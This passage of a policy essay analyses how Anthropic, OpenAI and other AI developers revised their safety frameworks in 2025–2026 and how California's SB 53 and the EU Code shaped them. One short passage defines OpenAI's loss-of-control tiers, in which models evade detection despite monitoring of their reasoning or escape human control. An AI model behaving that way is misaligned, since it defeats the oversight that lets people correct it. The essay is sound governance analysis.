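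They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have been a powerful signal that the danger was real, and publishing a report that the risk is too high while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic could have partly made up for the loss by promising minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it released its most capable models. And if the problem really is collective action, they argue, the company should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei proposed legislation nine months later, which partly answers that last point.

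GovAI's verdict is persuasive about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but rather lenient about how the company got there. The collective-action problem was already known. METR had discussed what a developer should do about reckless competitors in September 2023, and Anthropic's first policy had an exception for them. The company could therefore have described its commitment as conditional from the start.

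### What the later versions changed

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026, and none restored the commitment to pause. Most of the changes were small, but two moved a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to.

One revision changed the wording on novel weapons after Anthropic had admitted that Opus 4.7 fitted the old text. The other, on 8 July, added the exclusion for AI tools that speed up research without raising the overall pace of progress. The exclusion is logical because the threshold was always about the pace of progress, not individual researchers' output. But it also makes it harder to show that the threshold has been crossed, since the company can now point to other factors that are slowing it down.

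### Correcting a bad rule or avoiding a costly one

Companies can revise their frameworks in good faith. They wrote the early ones before anyone had applied one, and a company that never amended its policy would probably be ignoring it. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can examine the timing of a revision, the company's explanation and what replaced the old rule.

Timing is the most useful sign of why a company changed a rule. A company that amends a rule before it knows which models the rule will affect has little to gain from weakening it. An amendment a week before a launch deserves more suspicion, though practical problems with a rule also tend to appear when someone first has to apply it. A company's explanation is more convincing if the company admits what the change gives up and makes claims that outsiders can test. A replacement rule should address the same danger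 and set a requirement the company could fail to meet.

| Revision | Timing | Explanation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, April 2025 | Before any model reached High | Public, with conditions for use | Safeguards stronger than the rival's, and a public announcement |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Eight days before the first model that needed it | Brief, as a matter of scope | None for the insiders it excluded |
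| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Before a declared crossing, but with models near the upper biological threshold | Long and frank about past failures | Risk Reports, a Roadmap and a promise to match rivals |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, 2026 | After a model fitted the old wording | The old text missed the intended risk | A narrower threshold |
| Anthropic's exclusion for research tools, July 2026 | With the company close to the threshold | The threshold concerns overall progress | None |

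By these signs, the ASL-3 change looks most like avoidance. OpenAI's clause looks more like a deliberate choice to take competitors into account, which may be unwise but was not a way to escape an immediate burden.

Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy in Version 3.0 "before we reach these higher levels", but it had already found it "less clear" that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fell short of the upper biological threshold. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required safeguards that Anthropic had never defined. The rewrite therefore spared the company a requirement that it was close to facing. Anthropic was unusually open about this, and it has since delivered much of what it offered in exchange, publishing Risk Reports and meeting one of its Roadmap goals almost three months early. METR could criticise the first report's reasoning about automated research only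 because Anthropic had set it out.

A company's motives for weakening a rule would matter less if the weaker rule applied only to models that begin training after the change. The company could then correct a mistake without loosening the requirements for a model it was about to launch. Under Anthropic's policy, a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it, so a weaker rule could apply to a model that is about to launch.

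## Does writing the frameworks into law make them stronger or weaker?

New laws have made companies cover more dangers in their frameworks, but have done less to make them promise to stop when risks are too high. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document for regulators that covers more kinds of risk, and smaller disasters, than the company's voluntary policy. The firmest promises about safeguards and delays mostly remain in the voluntary policies. A law that enforces whatever a company writes gives it a reason to write little, though the law can limit this by requiring minimum contents.

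### What a penalty does to a promise

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation, so others have to guess whether it will keep the promise when doing so becomes expensive. A legal penalty should make the promise more believable. Anthropic gave this reason for supporting SB 53 in December 2025, arguing that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Senator Wiener also presented the bill as a way to make voluntary safety commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

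Supporters also argue that law protects careful companies. A company that delays a model to take precautions loses customers to rivals that skip them, and requiring the same precautions of every company prevents this.

The main objection is that SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own rules, however weak those rules are. A prosecutor could later use any specific promise in a framework against the company, so the company's lawyers have a reason to remove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a large developer could comply while declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

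This objection also undermines the argument about careless rivals. If only one of two rivals has promised to hold back a dangerous model, SB 53 makes that company wait and lets the other launch, so enforcement increases the disadvantage of being the only careful company. Because the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, publishing one no longer puts a company at a disadvantage, but writing a strict one still does.

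Larger fines would not solve the problem. Suppose a company could gain $50 million by breaking a promise and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught. Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, which is too small to make the promise much more credible or to give the company much reason to delete it. A $600 million fine would raise the expected penalty to $60 million. The company would then keep a promise it had already made, but it would also have a much stronger reason not to make one.

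### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says the policy describes best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the versions current in spring 2026.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
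|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | The most extreme, such as threats to human survival | Includes more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons | Two tiers, in a category that includes nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two tiers: meaningful help, and fully autonomous operations |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Two tiers, still exploratory |
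| Sabotage and automated research | Two thresholds | Two tiers, with automated research defined differently |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 or better for weapons, and plans for the other thresholds | A process for deciding whether a model needs more |
| Stopping | Delay in stated competitive conditions | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Models covered | Released models, and internal ones that add significant risk | Mainly released models |

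The legal document is stronger in the dangers it covers, because it includes cyber tiers that the voluntary policy lacks. The upper tier could well describe Claude Mythos Preview. These tiers may have contributed to Anthropic's decisions to hold back models in April and November 2026, although the company cited the first model's hacking ability and the state of its misuse classifiers.

Anthropic's voluntary policy makes firmer commitments than its compliance framework. In the policy, Anthropic promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections, which gives outsiders a fixed standard for comparison. The Future of Life Institute describes only general tools in the compliance framework, such as monitoring, classifiers and rewards for finding flaws, and quotes no rule about halting. The decision whether to proceed depends on how likely and how severe the remaining harm is, with a safety margin.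 Anthropic has also signed the EU's Code, so it must not proceed if it judges that risk unacceptable, but it makes the first judgement itself.

Anthropic published the compliance framework about two months before it dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 did not prevent that change, because the commitment was in a separate document. The law probably would not have prevented it even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework. Anthropic would have had to publish the new version with its reasons, which it did anyway.

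Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is poor evidence that SB 53 made the company promise less. Anthropic cited competition as its reason, and fear of fines would have given it more reason to weaken the legal document than the voluntary one. However, critics of this kind of law would expect a company to keep its more demanding promises outside the document that the law enforces, as Anthropic did.

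The separation also has an advantage, since a company can publish ambitious goals without its lawyers cutting them for fear of a fine. Companies can still face legal claims over voluntary texts. California's suit against OpenAI includes an allegation that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

### OpenAI's legal document

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and a public summary of the longer one the EU's Code requires. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, its second and third tiers closely match the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. In these areas, OpenAI makes much the same commitments in the legal document as in the voluntary one.

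It goes further on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not treat as a category. A model reaches the second tier if it can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI says these tiers, apart from the parts about AI improving itself, are exploratory and may change substantially.

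Under the legal document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless extra safeguards reduce it enough. The document is weaker than the Preparedness Framework in that it applies mainly to models the company has released, whereas the framework would also halt development at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards. The legal document is stricter in that it has no marginal-risk clause. This may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI defines no acceptable level and could consider rivals' models when it chooses one.

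The document names harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no tiers for it, so the complaint that OpenAI released models without assigning them the promised tiers applies only to the other three categories. OpenAI believes monitoring after release is a better response to manipulation than testing beforehand.

This omission has different consequences under the two laws. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, and OpenAI cannot break a promise about tiers it never defined. It faces a complaint about cyberattacks and loss of control partly because it was more specific about those risks, which gives it a reason to define less in the next version. Under the Code, leaving out the tiers would itself be a failure to comply, though OpenAI's unpublished European framework may contain them.

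### How the laws changed later versions

The Future of Life Institute lists one current framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with no separate legal text. The two risks below can help detect the influence of law, because SB 53 and the Code both cover loss of control, but only the Code covers manipulation.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
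|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (legal text) | Yes | Two tiers | Two exploratory tiers |
| OpenAI (legal text) | Yes | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Named, but no tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Levels for automated research and for stealth | One exploratory level |
| xAI | Yes | A numerical limit | No category |
| Meta | No | Two outcomes to prevent | No category |

All five companies cover loss of control. Three of the four that signed the Code also cover manipulation, and Meta, which did not sign, does not. Five companies are too few to prove much, and the fourth signatory, xAI, does not cover manipulation, although its document dates from August 2025, only a month after the final Code.

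Anthropic provides the clearest case. When it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The March 2026 version added manipulation, which Anthropic still listed in July. Its voluntary policy has no threshold for manipulation. European rules are the most likely explanation for the addition, since the Code includes this risk and SB 53 does not.

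Meta's case shows that a law can influence a company that fought it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups, and wanted federal law to override state rules. Yet Meta's April 2026 framework adds loss of control to the risks it covers and protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety, the phrase used in SB 53. It also promises Meta's head of risk the necessary "human, financial, and computational resources", wording close to that of the Code, which Meta refused to sign.

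Meta also broadened its definition of a critical risk to include models whose continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Previously, a model had to offer unique help to qualify.

Google's version 3.1, also from April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google may have added them because the laws cover much smaller disasters than the early voluntary frameworks did, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The company now also reviews its framework sooner if something has "materially undermined" its adherence to it, a test that resembles the Code's. The framework still names no outside auditor and no executive with the final say.

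METR's early work inspired the first frameworks, but its 2025 template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, draws mainly on the regulators' Code and only secondarily on the companies' own policies.

Legal duties may also have influenced voluntary policies. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 requires in quarterly summaries and the Code requires in Model Reports. Anthropic offered the Risk Reports partly to make up for dropping its commitment to pause, but it would have owed regulators some of that information anyway, so the reports mainly added public access to it.

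None of this made companies more willing to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own while expanding their frameworks. SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, but the Code does require companies to hold back if they find a risk unacceptable. That requirement may have made a separate public pledge seem less necessary, though competition is a simpler explanation for the companies' retreat.

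### Did companies write their own regulation?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. Anthropic had also proposed much of what SB 53 contains, including published frameworks, system cards and an exemption for small developers. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested making it illegal for a company to lie about following its own framework, and SB 53 prohibits such false statements.

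That is strong evidence of influence, but companies wanted different things. Meta opposed the RAISE Act, for example. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was proposing that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results, which is more than California requires.

In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that the companies the Code would regulate had their own workshops with its drafters, while most other participants had far fewer chances to influence the text. They argued that this access helped weaken the Code. The third draft was looser, which is consistent with their complaint but does not show who persuaded the drafters.

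The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* makes the usual defence for California, that regulators need the developers' knowledge. Developers do know more than anyone about how to test their models and which safeguards fail. But they have no special authority on how many deaths or how much damage the public should accept, and under the Code they also give the first answer to that question.

The Code's defenders can also point out that its minimum requirements include assessing manipulation, although OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from its own framework. That would be hard to explain if companies had simply written the Code for themselves. Companies probably had more influence over where the thresholds lie than over which subjects the Code covers.

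### Which design is least exposed to weak promises?

The three designs differ in how little a company can promise and still comply.

| Legal design | Weakest framework that complies | Main check on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the company's own text, as in SB 53 | Vague thresholds, with no promise to hold a model back | Public criticism |
| Set minimum contents, as in the Code | Measurable tiers for four risks, set as high as the AI Office will tolerate | A regulator's review |
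| Set the thresholds publicly, as some American proposals would | The company's own thresholds do not matter | A government test |

Enforcing a company's own framework is the most vulnerable approach. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", while managing catastrophic risk requires proof that companies have the necessary abilities and comply. The frameworks that SB 53 enforces were not strong to begin with, as their low scores from SaferAI showed.

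New York almost adopted a stricter law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have required reasonable protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. A company could not have met that standard just by promising little. But the final law's clause on thresholds is nearly the same as California's.

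Public thresholds are the hardest for a company to weaken, because it can't change them by editing its own document. They work only where officials can measure the danger, so cybersecurity is the obvious place to start. But if lobbying or bad judgement leads a government to set a threshold too high, the mistake affects every developer.

There is no accepted test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, so legally required minimum contents for frameworks are the better choice for that risk. The most useful requirement would be the precautionary approach that Anthropic and OpenAI take to their lower biological thresholds. Making it compulsory would stop them from abandoning it and make their competitors adopt it.

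Companies could still promise more than the law requires, and legislators should avoid discouraging them. The law could punish a company for lying about whether it kept an extra promise, but not for missing an ambitious target and admitting it. Anthropic's proposal on false statements came close to this. SB 53 also fines companies that fail to follow their frameworks. That is sensible for the commitments the law requires, but it gives companies a reason to put more ambitious ones in a separate document.
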